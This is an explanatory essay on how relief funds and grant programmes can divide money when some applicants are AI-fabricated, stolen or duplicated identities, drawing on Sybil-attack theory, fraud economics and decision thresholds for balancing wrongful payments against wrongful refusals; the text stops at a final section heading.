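# Allocating aid and funding when some claimants may be AI-fabricated identities

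## The problem of paying people who may not exist

Relief funds, benefit agencies and matching-grant rounds divide limited sums among people, most of whom their staff never meet. Applicants fill in a web form and may upload a document or join a video call, and the fund uses that evidence to decide whom to pay. Some applications are made in the names of people who do not exist, and some come from one person using many names. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, has made such applications easier to create.

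An invented example fund has $1,000,000 to give away as 2,000 grants of $500, and 3,000 real people qualify and apply. It receives 50,000 applications. The other 47,000 are from fake claimants, meaning identities that do not belong to the people controlling them. If the staff drew 2,000 applications at random, they could expect to pay about 120 real people, and about $940,000 would go to whoever ran the fakes. A real applicant's chance of a grant would fall from two in three to one in twenty-five. Checking every application would also be difficult, since at ten minutes each it would keep fifty people busy full-time for a month.

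### Invented, stolen and repeated identities

A fake claimant may be an invented person, a stolen identity or a duplicate. A synthetic identity is made of invented details, sometimes mixed with real ones, and matches no living person. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls these "Frankenstein" identities and distinguishes them from deepfakes, which are audio or video forgeries of a particular real person. A stolen identity is a real person's details used by someone else. Money Talks News reported in *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) that fraudsters used stolen details and AI-filled applications to draw US student aid. Duplicates occur when a real person applies more than once, for example under her own name, then her maiden name, then from her sister's address.

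An allocator can check four things, and each check exposes a different kind of fake.

To check whether a claimant exists, staff compare the name, birth date and identity number with official records. An invented person usually fails this check, unless the lookup is so shallow that a real identity number is enough to pass even when the other details are made up. A stolen identity passes because its owner exists.

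To check that applicants are who they claim to be, staff or software compare a live face with the portrait on a document, or send a code to an address already on file. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's manual for federal identity checks, recommends both measures against identity theft, along with a notice to the confirmed address so that the identity's real owner has a chance to object.

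Deduplication checks whether a person has already applied. It depends on something that repeats across that person's applications, such as a fingerprint, face, or bank account. A fund that matches only names will count a thief using fifty stolen names as fifty people.

Identity checks do not establish whether a person is in need. NIST's guidelines do not cover entitlement, and a well-off applicant with a genuine passport can pass an identity check.

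| Check | Invented person | Stolen identity | Same person twice | Real person, not in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person exist? | Stops most | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Is the applicant that person? | Stops, if staff confirm the document with its issuer | Stops most | Misses | Misses |
| Has this person applied already? | Stops only if a face, fingerprint or account repeats | Stops only if a face, fingerprint or account repeats | Stops most | Misses |
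| Is this person in need? | Stops, if the proof comes from official records | Misses when the real owner qualifies | Misses | Stops most |

A fund that only checks names against a register will pay claims made with stolen identities without noticing. Fraudsters who learn this have a strong reason to switch from inventing people to impersonating real ones.

### One actor, many names

Fake identities can take a fund's money by posing as recipients of aid, or as donors or voters if the fund lets the public influence where its money goes. Quadratic funding, for example, is a rule for matching donations in which the number of donors to a project counts for more than the size of their gifts. A hundred people giving $1 each bring a project far more matching money than one person giving $100, so a project owner with $100 to spare has a reason to pose as a hundred donors. Because these fake donors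 don't apply for aid, a fund that checks only its recipients can still lose its matching pool to them.

Computer scientists call either manoeuvre a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many participants in a system that treats each identity as a separate person. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Douceur was writing about networks in which computers store copies of one another's files. Storing copies on five machines doesn't protect a file if all five are the same machine using different names.

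Douceur's argument starts from a computer that knows the others only through the messages they send. With no trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a separate entity, it can establish that two identities are distinct in only one way, by demanding something that a single entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Four results limit how far this gets:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants.
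- If the tests do not all run at the same moment, there is no limit, since the attacker finishes one test and reuses the same machine for the next.
- If the system admits anyone for whom q accepted members vouch, attackers who hold q identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
- If the members doing the vouching do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members in turn, and get them all accepted.

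Without a central authority, one actor can always present many identities unless all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone at the same time. Douceur thought no large system could meet those conditions.

A relief fund's web form is much like such a system. Its puzzles are essays and video interviews, and its applicants have very unequal resources. Because the interviews happen one after another, one person with good software can sit through twenty of them under twenty names. But the proof does not apply to a fund that can meet applicants in person, because Douceur left physical links out of the model on the grounds that such a link already amounts to identification by a central authority. The paper also warns about relying on authorities that nobody chose. A fund that allows one application per phone number relies on phone companies to identify its applicants,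 and it will be easier to defraud if those companies start handing out numbers more freely.

A possible attack is not necessarily worthwhile. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give each fake name a cost and work out who gains. In their example, participants share a pot of 10 in proportion to the number of identities they present, and each identity costs 0.1. If the other participants present three in total, someone who presents one identity nets 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and someone who presents two nets 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. By the same formula, each additional identity up to the fourteenth increases the net gain.

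A rule is false-name-proof, or Sybil-proof, if nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity. Such rules exist, but an aid fund would find them hard to accept. For dividing a pot of money when people can freely create extra identities, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's solution is to shrink the total payout as more claimants appear, which would mean giving less after a large disaster than after a small one. For voting, they cite a proof that only two families of false-name-proof rules meet some ordinary fairness conditions, and neither decides by counting votes. In one, any single voter can get an option approved, and in the other, any single voter can veto it.

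### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful payment is money paid to a fake claimant, which economists call an inclusion error. A wrongful refusal, or exclusion error, occurs when the fund turns away a real, eligible person, delays help until it is useless, or discourages them from applying. The term does not cover the 1,000 real applicants in the example fund who would miss out even without any fakes, because the budget is too small to pay them. But since real applicants are competing for a fixed sum, every wrongful payment uses up $500 that one of them would have received.

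Most measures against wrongful payment cause some wrongful refusals. If the example fund demands a passport and a live selfie, it shuts out many fake claimants along with everyone who has no passport or no working camera. To reduce such refusals, NIST would have agencies offer trusted referees, trained staff who can decide a case when the applicant lacks the usual documents, and let someone who knows the applicant vouch for them. *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), an Alan Turing Institute report, is mostly about how fabricated identities get through, but it also lists "Do not exclude" among the principles for public identity systems. The reminder is needed because a wrongful payment may come to light when the real owner of the identity complains, whereas someone who gives up at the upload page never appears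 in the fund's records.

### What AI makes cheaper

*Personhood credentials* (2024), a proposal for letting people prove online that they are human, noted that AI was becoming harder to tell from people and cheaper to run at scale. The evidence since then is stronger for some parts of an application than for others.

AI's role in forging documents is the most disputed part of the problem. The website OnlyFake sold pictures of passports and driving licences, styled as scans or as photographs taken on a table. Its operator pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site produced more than 10,000 images and offered packages of up to 1,000. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) gives a price of roughly $15 each and describes the images as AI-generated.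 Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, doubts this and thinks such sites mostly fill in ready-made templates, perhaps with AI-generated portraits. Vinogradov also tested public image generators and found that their images copied the look of a document but failed an expert's inspection of its structure and security features.

That was one examiner's judgement of a few illustrative images, and a fund can infer little from it about its own upload page, where no examiner checks the images. Das and colleagues tested automated detectors on forged cards of a kind new to the software, and even the best public detectors accepted more than a quarter as genuine. If a fund accepts a photograph of a document as proof, it hardly matters whether a neural network or a template produced the picture.

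Live faces are harder to fake than still ones. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) surveyed face-swapping tools and judged that only a minority work in real time, and most tools for feeding false video into an identity check seem weak against systems that give unpredictable prompts. The survey relied on the face-swappers' own documentation, and it forecast better fakes within 12 to 15 months. Faked voices succeeded earlier. Vinogradov recalls a 2019 case in which fraudsters used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000.

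Written statements have lost most of their value as evidence. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a test in which AI-written texts were correctly identified only about 40% of the time. Follow-up questions used to be the remedy, because liars had to keep their answers consistent. But Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent that kept a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

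AI's largest saving for fraudsters may be in labour. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes AI agents that navigate websites and submit forms cheaply and without tiring. The best measurements of how often this happens come from survey research. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran five detection tests on seven platforms. Depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, against 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed were probably humans pasting in text. The platforms with low rates had enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

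Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. The tests never caught it, but the researchers were reassured that it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. A relief fund cannot take the same reassurance, because $6.23 is only a little over one per cent of a $500 grant.

### What AI does not make cheaper

A fabricated claimant still needs an account to receive the money. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in January 2026 that criminals were selling US identity profiles for $45 to $100, while cryptocurrency accounts that had already passed verification fetched $200 to $400. Researchers at AMLTRIX attributed the gap to how often criminals fail the live checks they attempt themselves. The working account is therefore the expensive part of a fake, but it doesn't prove that the claimant is real. A 2025 report by the UN Office on Drugs and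 Crime, quoted by CFOtech Asia, found that organised fraudsters commonly hold accounts in "fake, stolen, or borrowed" names. Borrowed names are a particular problem because the person named is real and may cooperate with the fraudster.

An AI-fabricated claimant cannot appear in person. At NIST's highest level of identity assurance, a trained staff member meets the applicant and records a biometric such as a fingerprint. A fraudster can still hire or deceive real people into turning up, but each accomplice can be at only one counter at a time. This makes in-person checks close to the simultaneous test of identities that Douceur thought large computer networks could never run. However, appearing in person is difficult for honest applicants who are ill, far away or at work.

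### The allocator's tools

Online or in-person identity checks test whether a claimant exists, is who they claim to be and has not applied before. A fund can run them in stages, with light checks for everyone and heavier ones where something looks wrong. A lottery distributes scarce grants at random among the applicants who pass, so anyone who enters twice has a better chance of winning. Vouching lets a neighbour, a teacher or a local charity confirm the identity of a claimant who has no papers. A deposit or fee makes each extra identity cost money, but the people who most need aid may be unable to pay it. An ordeal is a burden, such as a queue, a journey or a long form, meant to put off those who need the aid least, and AI has made long forms a much weaker deterrent. Quadratic funding lets donors choose between projects, so its soundness depends on how accurately the fund counts separate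 donors.

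## Estimating how many fakes a fund will attract

The number of fakes a fund attracts depends mostly on how much a fake costs to make and how much it is likely to bring in. If a fake costs $20 to make, any fraudster who hears of the fund will keep making them as long as each brings in more than $20 on average. The fund's managers can therefore estimate the number of fakes before the first application comes in.

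### Entry until a claim is worth its cost

Suppose that a fund of B dollars gives every claimant the same expected amount, either as an equal share or as an equal chance of a grant. There are n real claimants and m fakes, and each fake costs c. A claim is worth B/(n + m) on average. While that is more than c, another fake pays for itself and somebody makes it. Entry stops when B/(n + m) = c, which gives

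m = B/c − n.

Real people receive the fraction n/(n + m) of the money, which equals nc/B.

For the example fund, B is $1,000,000 and n is 3,000. If each fake costs $20, the fund attracts the 50,000 applications described earlier, 47,000 of them fake, and real people receive 6% of the money, or $60,000.

The fraudsters as a group gain nothing, because they spend $940,000 on fakes to collect $940,000. Most of the fund ends up paying for forgery. Real applicants together receive nc, which is $60,000, whatever the size of the fund B. Doubling the fund to $2,000,000 would bring in 50,000 more fakes and no extra money for real applicants. If each fake cost more than $333, which is what a claim is worth when only the 3,000 real people apply, there would be no fakes.

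A gang with no rivals would stop much sooner, because each fake it adds lowers the value of those it has already submitted. Its profit is Bm/(n + m) − cm, which is largest when the total number of claims is √(nB/c). For the example fund, that is about 12,250 claims, which leaves real applicants with 24% of the money and the gang with a profit of about $570,000. Competition between gangs removes that profit and leaves real applicants with less. Two rival gangs would push the total to about 27,700 claims, and ten would push it to about 45,300. Since a fund rarely knows how many gangs it faces, the open-entry figure is safer to plan for.

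Real applicants may also start using extra names. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna worked out what happens when every participant is willing to do so. If ten people compete for their pot of 10 and each identity costs 0.1, their formula implies that each person would present nine identities. Together they would spend nine-tenths of the pot on identities, leaving each person with 0.1.

These calculations treat c as fixed, but Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that if fraudsters buy identities from someone else, the price depends on supply and demand. A rush on one fund could use up the cheap stolen identities and make the rest more expensive. Fraudsters also need time to hear of a fund, and fear of prosecution effectively raises c for some of them. The figure of 47,000 is therefore closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

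### What a check does to the price

Suppose the fund runs a check that stops a share q of the fakes and wrongly refuses a share f of the real applicants. To get one fake through, a fraudster has to make 1/(1 − q) of them on average, at a total cost of c/(1 − q). This cost replaces c in the entry model.

If a check stops 98% of fakes, a fraudster must make fifty on average to get one through. At $20 each, that costs $1,000, twice the size of a grant, so making fakes isn't worthwhile. If the check also wrongly refuses 5% of the 3,000 real applicants, 150 of them lose their chance at a grant and the other 2,850 share the whole fund.

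If AI tools then cut the cost of a fake to $1 and the check stays equally accurate, a passing fake identity costs $50. Fraudsters keep submitting fakes until 20,000 claims have passed, of which only 2,850 are real. The other 17,150 are fakes, out of about 857,500 submitted. Real people receive 14% of the money, even though the check still catches 98% of fakes.

| Cost of a fake | Price of a passing identity | Fakes made | Fakes that pass | Real people's share |
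|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| $10 | $500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| $5 | $250 | 57,500 | 1,150 | 71% |
| $2.50 | $125 | 257,500 | 5,150 | 36% |
| $1 | $50 | 857,500 | 17,150 | 14% |

Fakes start to enter the pool when they cost less than about $7 each. With only real applicants in the pool, a claim that passes is worth $351, and the check keeps fakes out as long as getting one through costs more than that on average. The share of fakes that the check can miss and still keep them out therefore falls in proportion to the cost of a fake, from 5.7% at $20 to under 0.3% at $1. Any fixed detection rate short of 100% fails once fakes are cheap enough, and it can fail abruptly. The fund attracts no fakes when they cost $10 each, but 57,500 when they cost $5. If fakes cost $1, the fund would also spend about $430,000 on screening, at 50 cents an application.

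The formula also assumes that each fake's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. That is optimistic for the fund, because a fraudster who finds a document template or video that passes can reuse it under another name. A detection rate that a vendor measured on last year's fakes is probably too high for this year's. Raising q usually raises f as well, so how strict to be is a separate decision.

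### How a pool of fakes drives out support

As c falls and fakes fill the pool, the people who finance the fund have less reason to keep financing it. In the example fund, if there is no check and each fake costs $20, real applicants receive $60,000 in total whether the fund holds $60,000 or $1,000,000. Any money beyond the first $60,000 attracts fakes and is paid to them. A donor who knew this would sensibly give only $60,000, which provides $20 for each real applicant. Legislators who hear only that most claims were fake may cut the programme altogether.

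Real applicants may give up too. Open entry holds the average value of a claim at c, so if c is $20, applying isn't worthwhile for anyone who would lose half a day's wages filling in the form. When these people drop out, the value of a claim rises, and more fakes arrive until it falls back to $20. If applying cost every real applicant more than $20, the pool would end up entirely fake.

Economists call this kind of decline adverse selection, meaning that the terms on offer attract the wrong participants and put off the right ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes it with a model of used cars. The cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and only the owner knows a car's quality. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p, owners offer only cars of quality below p, so the average car on sale has quality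 p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives away as well as the sums that cheats take.

A relief fund resembles Akerlof's used-car market in that the payer sees only an average. But the owner of a good car who refuses a low price still has the car, whereas a flood victim who stops applying gets nothing, and so may keep applying at odds the car owner would turn down. Real people could therefore stay in the pool longer than good cars stay on the market. In other ways the fund is worse off, because fraudsters can keep making fakes for as long as it is profitable, while the stock of bad cars in Akerlof's market is fixed. Most of the harm when a donor walks away also falls on the applicants, rather than on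 the donor as it would on a buyer who gave up on used cars.

### Why free identities defeat equal grants

A fund might look for a false-name-proof way to divide its money instead of trying to catch fakes. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) gave an early formal definition, which requires that every bidder do best by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the others do. Bidders in their model can use several identifiers, such as email addresses, but cannot impersonate another real bidder, so the theory covers invented people and duplicates but not stolen identities.

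One of their examples shows how an extra name can save a bidder money even where honest bidding is otherwise the best strategy. Two goods are for sale. One bidder offers 12 for the pair, and a second values the goods at 7 each. Under a standard rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, winners pay the loss their presence causes the other bidders. If the second bidder uses one name, they win both goods and pay 12, which is what the first bidder loses. If they use two names, each name wins one good and pays only 5, because the rule counts the other name's 7 as a benefit to somebody else, so the total is 10. Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no false-name-proof auction of several goods can always give them to the people who value them most.

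The loss from insisting on false-name-proofness is far greater with equal grants. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), a paper about paying people who supply data, gives the smallest case. Two parties split a sum equally, and when one appears under two names, its share rises from one half to two-thirds.

To see what it would take to remove the temptation, let t(n) be the grant that each of n claimants receives. Someone who adds a second, free identity turns n claimants into n + 1 and collects two grants of t(n + 1). The extra name is useless only if

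2t(n + 1) ≤ t(n).

So each additional claimant has to cut everyone's grant by at least half. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that the most generous rule of this kind cuts it by exactly half, so each of n claimants receives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the pot.

If the example fund adopted this rule, one claimant would receive $1,000,000 and two would receive $500,000 each. Ten would receive about $1,950 each, and the fund would keep 98% of its money. With 28 claimants, each would receive less than a cent. The fund has 3,000 real applicants, so the rule would protect it from free fakes, but no real applicant would be paid either.

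Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, studied groups that split the cost of something they can bar non-payers from using, such as a park with an entrance fee. The paper shows that, under some ordinary conditions, the worst case for Sybil-proof rules deteriorates in proportion to the number of participants. The Shapley value mechanism, a familiar rule that is not Sybil-proof, keeps its much milder worst case even when people use false names. A rule that some people can game may therefore do better than a Sybil-proof one. Equal grants lack this resilience, because under open entry the fakes take nearly everything.

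Some rules avoid the halving by basing payment on something that extra names cannot multiply. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) concerns prizes for improving a record score. If the prize is a fixed amount per unit of progress, a contestant who reports one advance as two smaller ones under two names earns the same total. Economists studying bankruptcy considered claimants who introduce new creditors as early as 1993, according to *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025). A rule that pays creditors in proportion to what they are owed resists this tactic, because a debt of $100 split between two names is still $100. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, proved a similar result for an auction in which bidders must back their budgets with money held in escrow.

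For a relief fund, the nearest equivalent is to pay per damaged house, or per dollar of documented loss, regardless of how many people claim it. This works only if the fund can verify the loss itself. Paying claimants in proportion to the money they lock up would also be Sybil-proof, but it would send the most aid to the richest applicants.

### When a grant is small enough to be safe

The halving result applies when identities are free. If each costs c, capping each claimant's payment at c is a much simpler rule and is enough. Someone who adds k extra names then spends kc on them and gets back at most kc, and may receive less on the original claim because more claimants share the pool.

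*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) applies the same principle to voting. In a tied majority vote, one extra ballot raises an option's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so an extra identity is very valuable. The paper describes a rule under which each vote of lead adds only one percentage point to the chance of winning. An extra ballot is then worth at most $1 to a voter who values victory at $100, so that voter has no reason to pay more than $1 for an identity. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) derives a similar cost threshold for large markets in which people exchange bundles of goods.

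Without a check, the example fund could safely pay $20 a person, or $60,000 for 3,000 people. Under open entry, the same $60,000 would have reached them, but the fund would have spent the full $1,000,000 instead of keeping the other $940,000. With a check, the safe limit rises to the average cost of getting one fake past the check. If a fake costs $20 to make, grants of $500 are safe when the check stops at least 96% of fakes. If a fake costs $1, the check has to stop at least 99.8%. This test is slightly stricter than the entry model's, because it holds even if so few real people apply that every claim that passes wins a full grant. A fund can also raise c, the cost of a fake, directly by asking for a deposit.

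### What a fake costs in practice

At the criminal-market prices quoted earlier, a fake with its own identity profile and verified cryptocurrency account would cost between $245 and $500. The example fund would attract about 1,100 fakes at $245 each and none at $500. But if the fund lets one $200 account collect fifty grants, the account adds only $4 to the cost of each claim. A fake with a $45 profile then costs $49, and the expected number of fakes rises to about 17,400. Whether claims can share a payout account may therefore affect the number of fakes more than the quality of the forged documents does.

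Fraudsters can spread the cost of a profile in the same way. Government Technology's *Fraud in Focus*, sponsored content based on data from the identity-verification vendor Socure, reports that 25.2% of fraud attempts were aimed at more than one government agency. Once a profile has earned back its price elsewhere, the only expense of using it again is the labour of applying, which AI reduces.

Advertised prices are also unreliable in themselves. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, by Herley and Florêncio, examines the chat channels where thieves offered stolen card numbers and bank logins in the 2000s. The security company Symantec had found card numbers on offer for between $0.50 and $12, even when the available balance was thousands of dollars. Herley and Florêncio gave two reasons for the low prices. Many sellers took the money and delivered nothing, so buyers discounted every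 offer, as in Akerlof's market. The goods were also easy to steal but hard to turn into cash.

Those prices are old and concern card numbers, but the same reasoning applies to identities. If only half the identities a buyer purchases work, each working one costs double the list price. Organised gangs that steal their own data, or deal only with trusted partners, avoid that loss, so the advertised price can overstate the cost for gangs and understate it for amateurs. If identities are cheap because they are hard to turn into money, a fund that pays out quickly on weak evidence gives thieves a new way to cash them in.

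Herley and Florêncio had also found evidence of the crowding that the entry model predicts. Their earlier work showed that phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages, behaved like an overused common pasture, where newcomers drove total returns down. They thought that inflated estimates of criminal earnings attracted more criminals. If they are right, a fund that announces huge losses to fraud may attract more fraud.

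### How many arrive, and of what kind

There is little public evidence on how many fake claims a fund will attract. GAO's *Fraud and Improper Payments*, 2026 testimony from the US Congress's audit office, notes that organised groups may submit thousands of benefit applications in a short period, often with similar identifying details. Its estimate that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year is of little use here because it covers every kind of deliberate misrepresentation, including by people who use their own names.

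Vendors publish more specific numbers, but they sell fraud-detection products and choose what to count. Socure described three fraud rings from late 2024 and early 2025 that made about 60, 36 and 120 attempts on government programmes. These figures are far below the thousands that GAO mentions, perhaps because Socure could trace only attempts that shared emails or phone numbers. The largest ring used seven phone numbers for its 120 attempts, about seventeen per number, which suggests that even a simple limit on reusing numbers would have made its fraud harder.

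*2025 Identity Fraud Trends Impacting Government Agencies*, a report by the credit bureau TransUnion, classed 6.7% of government transactions as suspected digital fraud, far below the 94% of fakes in the example fund. If 6.7% of the example fund's applicants were fake and new fraudsters had stopped entering, an identity that passes the fund's checks would have to cost about $311. The low rate could also mean that more fraudsters were still to come, or that many transactions in TransUnion's data offered them little to steal. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and a new fund that pays cash to strangers should not treat it as a forecast.

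On the mix of stolen and synthetic identities, the vendors appear to contradict one another:

| Vendor and source | Synthetic identities | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Socure, in Government Technology | 20.3% | Identity fraud attempts on government programmes (the other 79.7% used stolen identities) |
| TransUnion | 0.08% | All digital identity checks by government agencies, honest applicants included |
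| LexisNexis, in Biometric Update | 11% | Reported fraud in finance, e-commerce, communications, media and gaming |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different denominators in the last column. TransUnion divides by everyone who went through a check, and most of them were honest, so its figure is tiny. The LexisNexis figure, which Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025* (2026) reported, comes from commercial transactions, where the largest category, at 38%, was customers cheating under their own names, for example by falsely disputing a charge. Socure's two-way split leaves out such customers, which makes its synthetic share larger.

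The different bases do not fully explain the gap between the vendors' figures. Measured against TransUnion's 6.7% rate of suspected fraud, its synthetic cases make up only about 1% of fraud, compared with 20% for Socure. That comparison is rough, because one TransUnion figure counts checks and the other counts transactions. Each vendor also uses its own software to decide what looks synthetic, and cannot count the fakes it misses. TransUnion found that Social Security numbers failed to match in 13.2% of government checks, 165 times its rate for synthetic identities. Typing errors and changed surnames presumably account for many of these mismatches. At that rate, a fund that refused everyone with a mismatch would turn away about one applicant in eight.

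A fund can use Socure's split to estimate the value of a simple register lookup. If the lookup stopped every synthetic identity and no stolen ones, q would be about 20%, because one fake in five is synthetic. The price of a passing identity would then rise only from $20 to $25, and only until fraudsters switched to stolen identities, whose price the lookup does not raise.

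## Deciding how strict to be and measuring both errors

Most checks that stop fake claimants also turn away some real people, so a fund has to balance the two errors when it decides how much evidence of fakery is enough to refuse someone.

### A score and a cut-off

In most checks, staff or software combine the evidence on an application into one score that rises with suspicion. The evidence might include how well a selfie matches a passport photograph and whether the phone number appears on other claims. The fund refuses everyone who scores above a cut-off. Some honest applicants have blurry photographs or borrowed phones, and some fakes look flawless, so the two groups' scores overlap. Lowering the cut-off therefore catches more fakes but also refuses more real people.

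To find the best cut-off, consider all the applicants who get one particular score. Suppose 6% of fakes and 2% of real applicants get it. If 3,000 of each apply, the group contains 180 fakes and 60 real people, and the fund can't tell them apart by score. It can either pay everyone in the group, including the fakes, or refuse everyone, including the real people. Refusing is better unless turning away a real person does more than three times as much harm as paying a fake.

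In general, the fund should refuse applicants with a given score when

likelihood ratio > (harm of refusing a real person × share of real applicants) / (harm of paying a fake × share of fakes).

The likelihood ratio is the percentage of fakes who get that score divided by the percentage of real applicants who get it, so here it is 3. Each harm is how much worse it is to decide wrongly about one person than to decide rightly. It can be in dollars or any other unit, because only the ratio of the two harms matters. The shares are of everyone who applies, before any check. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the rule to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. It recommends the rule for problems as different as cancer screening and finding cracks in aircraft wings, but reports that few people used it.

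Suppose that the example fund receives 3,000 real and 3,000 fake applications and, for the moment, that it can pay everyone who passes the check. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is enough to describe how good the check is. At a distance of 2.93, a cut-off that catches 90% of fakes refuses 5% of real people. The fund then pays 300 fakes and refuses 150 real people.

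The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is 1.7, so the cut-off is right only if refusing a real person is 1.7 times as harmful as paying a fake. Every cut-off implies such a ratio, including a software vendor's default. In the table, the ratio stays at 1.7 wherever the fund follows the rule, while the number and quality of the fakes vary.

| Fakes applying | Distance between averages | How the fund sets its cut-off | Fakes paid | Real people refused, of 3,000 |
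|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | 2.93 | Follows the rule | 76 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 2.93 | Follows the rule | 300 | 150 |
| 47,000 | 2.93 | Follows the rule | 620 | 720 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | Leaves it unchanged | 1,670 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | Holds fakes to 300 | 300 | 1,240 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | Follows the rule | 1,040 | 400 |

The first three rows show why a fund should not copy another fund's settings. With 215 fakes, or 6.7% of applications, the rule lets about a third of them through to avoid refusing more than a handful of real people. With 47,000 fakes, the same check and values lead the fund to refuse almost a quarter of its real applicants.

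In the last three rows, the two averages are closer together because the fakes are better. A manager who has promised to pay no more than 300 fakes must now refuse about 1,240 real people, or 41% of them. That cut-off implies that refusing a real person is less than half as harmful as paying a fake, although the fund's view of the harms has not changed. If the manager keeps the original weighting of the two harms, the fund pays about 1,040 fakes and refuses about 400 real people. This is the least harmful result available, but the harm is about three times what it was before the fakes improved.

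Some evidence suggests that the averages are moving closer in practice. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* describes an analysis by Socure of nearly 100 million consumer transactions. Between November 2023 and August 2025, the links Socure could find between fraudulent identities and addresses fell by 10%, and links to email addresses fell by 13%. The likely reason is that fraudsters have stopped reusing details. Socure sponsored the report, but its explanation is plausible because software makes new email addresses easy to create.

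When this happens, better evidence helps both groups, whereas moving the cut-off helps one at the expense of the other. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. The radiologists found 80% of cancers with these aids and 67% without them, at the same rate of false alarms. A fund can also set two cut-offs, paying people below the lower one, refusing people above the higher one and asking those in between for more proof, much as US student aid now sorts applicants by risk.

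The rule assumes a fixed number of fakes, so it suits a fund sorting applications it has already received. A fund choosing its requirements for the next round must also allow for the extra fakes that a looser check will attract.

### Putting numbers on the two harms

Paying a fake costs the example fund $500, and it may also discourage donors. Suppose the fund pays 300 fakes and the bad publicity costs it $150,000 in donations the next year. That adds $500 per fake, so the fund should enter $1,000 in the rule as the cost of paying one.

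The effect on donors is hard to predict. GAO told Congress that fraud and improper payments erode public trust. But when the cash-aid charity GiveDirectly disclosed that its own staff had stolen from one of its programmes, accounting professor Brian Mittendorf thought such openness could increase donors' trust, according to The NonProfit Times' *Officials Hope Transparency On Theft Will Blunt Criticism*.

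Wrongful refusals rarely cause a scandal, so a fund that cares a lot about publicity will tend to be too strict. US law has a similar bias. It defines an improper payment as one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and GAO notes that agencies must also count payments that have too little paperwork to judge. People whom an agency wrongly refuses receive no payment, so the estimate of improper payments leaves them out. An agency can therefore improve its figures by demanding more documents, even if most of the people who then give up are eligible.

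The harm of refusing a real person depends on what the grant is worth to them. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, compared ways of distributing cash in Indonesia and Peru. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a household's income, so it is worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. They reached similar conclusions when they assumed it was worth only twice as much.

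An appeal process makes wrongful refusal less harmful. Suppose a permanent refusal does $1,000 of harm and a month's delay does $200. If 60% of wrongly refused claimants succeed on appeal, the average harm is 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $200 = $520. This roughly halves the harm and justifies refusing claims at a lower level of suspicion, but only if the fund has the staff to hear appeals within the month.

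The calculation changes again when there are more applicants than grants. The example fund has only 2,000 grants, which it could allocate by lottery among those who pass. Refusing one real applicant then improves everyone else's chances, and the grant usually goes to another real person. With the better fakes, a cut-off that lets through only 300 of them leaves 1,759 real people in the draw, and about 1,710 grants reach real people. Under the looser cut-off, which refuses only 400 real people, about 1,430 grants do.

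If all real applicants are equally needy, an oversubscribed fund should be strict. But checks do not refuse people at random. If most of those refused lack a passport, smartphone or fixed address, strictness moves grants from poorer applicants to better-off ones. Under Hanna and Olken's formula, a dollar is worth one-eighth as much to a household with twice the income.

### Pay first, verify first, or pay everyone

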